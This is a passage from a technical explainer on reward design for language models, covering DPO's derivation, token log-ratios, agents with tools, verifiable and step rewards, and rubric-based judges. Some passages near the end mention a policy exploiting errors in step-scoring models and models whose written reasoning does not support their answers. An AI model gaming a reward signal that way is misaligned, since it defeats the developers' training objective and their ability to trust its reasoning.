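Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the best policy does not change. The constant may differ between prompts, just as the constant added to returns may differ between starting states.

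The scale of the rewards matters, as in the earlier case of two options, because the policy depends on r/λ. In the two-token example, if the reference model gives each response a probability of 0.25 and λ is 1, the trained model produces the best response, ab, with probability 0.53. That probability would be 0.28 if all the returns were ten times smaller, and above 0.999 if they were ten times larger.

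### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for the best policy also works in reverse. Taking logarithms gives

r(x, y) = λ ln(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + λ ln Z(x)

The last term is hard to compute, because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. In the Boltzmann comparison model with β = 1, it cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(λ ln(π*(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − λ ln(π*(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)))

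Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits this formula to the comparisons by adjusting the language model itself, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to six billion parameters and found that DPO did as well as or better than the usual method at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions.

The derivation is about identifiability. Comparisons of responses to the same prompt determine the reward up to one constant per prompt, and the best policy under the penalty depends on everything about the reward except these constants. The data and the policy therefore determine each other. Without the penalty, the policy would not determine the data, since the best policy was the same whether C was worth 4 or 40. With the penalty, a better response gets more probability, so the policy also reflects how much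 better it is.

The result assumes that β is known and that comparisons are unlimited. If raters are twice as reliable as the formula assumes, DPO produces the policy for rewards twice as large, which is equivalent to halving the penalty. If the data contain only one comparison of two responses, the fit keeps improving as the probability of the losing response falls towards zero, whatever the value of λ. The same problem arose earlier for the fitted return of a sequence that never lost, but here DPO fits the model's behaviour instead of a return.

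### What the log-ratios say about tokens

The 2024 paper applies the same argument to single tokens. With deterministic transitions and γ = 1, the best policy satisfies

λ ln(π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

where V* is the value of a partial text, including the penalty, and s′ is the text after adding token a. The right side is the reward after potential shaping with V* as the potential. Adding up the log-ratios along a response gives its return minus V* of the prompt, and that last term cancels in comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every family of rewards related by shaping has a member of this form. A DPO-trained model thus implies a number for every token, although people judged only complete responses.

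The token rewards are still ambiguous, because these numbers are only one member of the family, and which member depends on the reference model. The table compares the even reference model with one that, when the first token is *a*, generates another *a* 90% of the time, again with λ = 1.

| Token | Log-ratio, even reference | Log-ratio, reference that usually writes a after a |
|---|---|---|
| a as first token | 0.19 | −0.28 |
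| b as first token | −0.24 | 0.22 |
| a after a | −1.43 | −0.49 |
| b after a | 0.57 | 1.51 |
| a or b after b | 0 | 0 |

People's preferences are the same in both columns, but beginning with "a" looks good in one and bad in the other. Beginning with "a" is useful only if the model then writes "b", and the penalty makes this harder for the second model. The numbers measure how useful a token is to a model given its particular starting point.

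In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues tested whether the log-ratios locate mistakes. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to $250,000 and the job to a management position. In a DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters, the log-ratios changed mainly at the wrong words. They present this as a qualitative indication from a few examples.

The log-ratios also explain why the probability of preferred responses often falls during DPO training. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the log-ratio is minus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is never positive. In the two-token example with the even reference, this average is −0.24. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred responses first, which makes those responses typical of the reference model, so their log-ratios must fall on average.

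### Agents that use tools

An agent that searches the web or runs code no longer meets all these conditions. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the two settings, and the table adds the token-by-token description to that comparison.

| | Response as one action | Token by token | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Prompt | Prompt and tokens so far | State of the world, partly hidden from the agent |
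| Action | Whole response | Next token | Text or a tool call |
| Transition | The episode ends | Deterministic | May be random |
| Reward | One score | Usually one score at the end | Score for the task, sometimes also for steps |
| Discount factor | 1 | 1 | Below 1 |

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses the example of a shopping task in which the agent searches and clicks. The agent sees the instruction and the current web page but not the shop's database. A modeller can restore the Markov property by treating everything the agent has written and seen as the state, but the website's replies are then random from the agent's point of view.

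Random replies break the link between log-ratios and returns. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, show that the reward for a step then equals

λ ln(π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) + V*(s) − expected value of V*(s′)

Over an episode, the return is V* of the starting state, plus the log-ratios, plus a luck term that sums V*(s′) minus its expected value over all steps. Suppose an agent runs a search that succeeds half the time, and then has no more choices to make. The return is 2 if the search succeeds and 0 if it fails. With β = 1, people prefer the successful episode with probability 0.88, but the DPO formula gives 0.5 because the agent's actions are the same in both episodes. A separate reward model avoids this mistake because it can give the two search results different rewards.

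The log-ratio still equals the action's optimal advantage, including the effect of the penalty. Oh and colleagues therefore use it to judge an agent's steps after training, by comparing the trained model with an earlier version. Across five benchmarks and four model families, this method selected good attempts and predicted failures better than measures of the model's confidence, and it outperformed reward models trained for the purpose. The proof assumes a perfectly optimised policy and the right reference model, but Oh and colleagues were limited to public pairs of models, so the experiments support the method better than the theorem does.

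Episodes also vary in length because the agent decides when to stop, so, as in the maze, adding a constant to the reward at every step would change the best policy. Discounting makes success worth less the more steps it takes. With γ = 0.99 per tool call, success after 100 calls has 37% of the value of immediate success.

### How training uses rewards now

Preference comparisons now supply only part of the reward. Lambert, writing in September 2026, divides the later training of language models into imitation of good answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the result is right. He says preference training mainly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure. The standard reward model is still a language model with one numerical output, fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula.

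NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that the main stage of reinforcement learning used checked rewards across many tasks, and that training on human preferences came last. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a newer system that trains on both at once and sends each sample to the appropriate checker or reward model. For example, a program written for a competition problem earns 1 if it gets full credit on the tests and 0 otherwise.

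For such tasks the reward is known, so nobody has to infer it from choices, but the check may not cover everything people want. A check of the final answer gives a lucky guess the same return as sound reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewards for the final answer are not enough to ensure that a model's written reasoning can be verified or contributes to its answer.

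One response is to reward individual steps. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) extracts claims from the reasoning, checks them automatically, and adds the result to the reward for a correct answer. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) scores an agent's actions against written criteria, such as whether a tool call was accurate, and penalises repeated errors turn by turn. Where no automatic check exists, developers can train a model to score steps, but *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such models can be biased and that a policy may exploit their errors. Step scores are especially hard to collect for agents because, as Oh and colleagues note, nobody can rerun an episode from the middle after the agent has sent an email or deleted a file. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, a method that avoids step labels by deriving step rewards from the final results.

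Step rewards usually change the objective as well as the speed of learning. If each valid step adds 0.1 to the score and a correct answer adds 1, a wrong solution with 15 valid steps scores 1.5, while a correct one with four valid steps scores 1.4. Rewarding each step by the change in the estimated chance of success would avoid this, because the changes add up to the final result minus the estimate at the start, as in potential shaping. Tests of simple mixtures of step and outcome rewards have given uneven results. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained small models on school mathematics and found that step rewards alone gave the highest accuracy, 63.7%, but that a mixture of 10% step reward and 90% outcome reward did worse than outcome reward alone.

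Language models increasingly judge responses to tasks that have no right answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all use written criteria of some kind in training or in preparing data, though often with little documentation. NVIDIA's judge for Nemotron 3.5 compares every response with a fixed response from another model, Gemma 4, and averages its scores on several criteria. Like the reference sequence in the proof about returns, the fixed response sets a zero point, here one for each prompt. The judge determines the scale of the scores, and how well they reflect human preferences depends on the data it was trained on.

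Nemotron 3.5 Super's developers then trained separate specialist models, including one for human preferences, and combined them. The final model writes a response, and each token receives the signal

ln(specialist's probability of the token) − ln(the model's own probability of the token)

This gives feedback on every token without dividing a human judgment among the tokens. The specialist learned mostly from scores for whole responses, so its token probabilities, like DPO's log-ratios, depend on the model it started from. Lambert lists several other recent models that use this method, but notes that practice varies widely and that the developers of the most complex models have not published their full training details.
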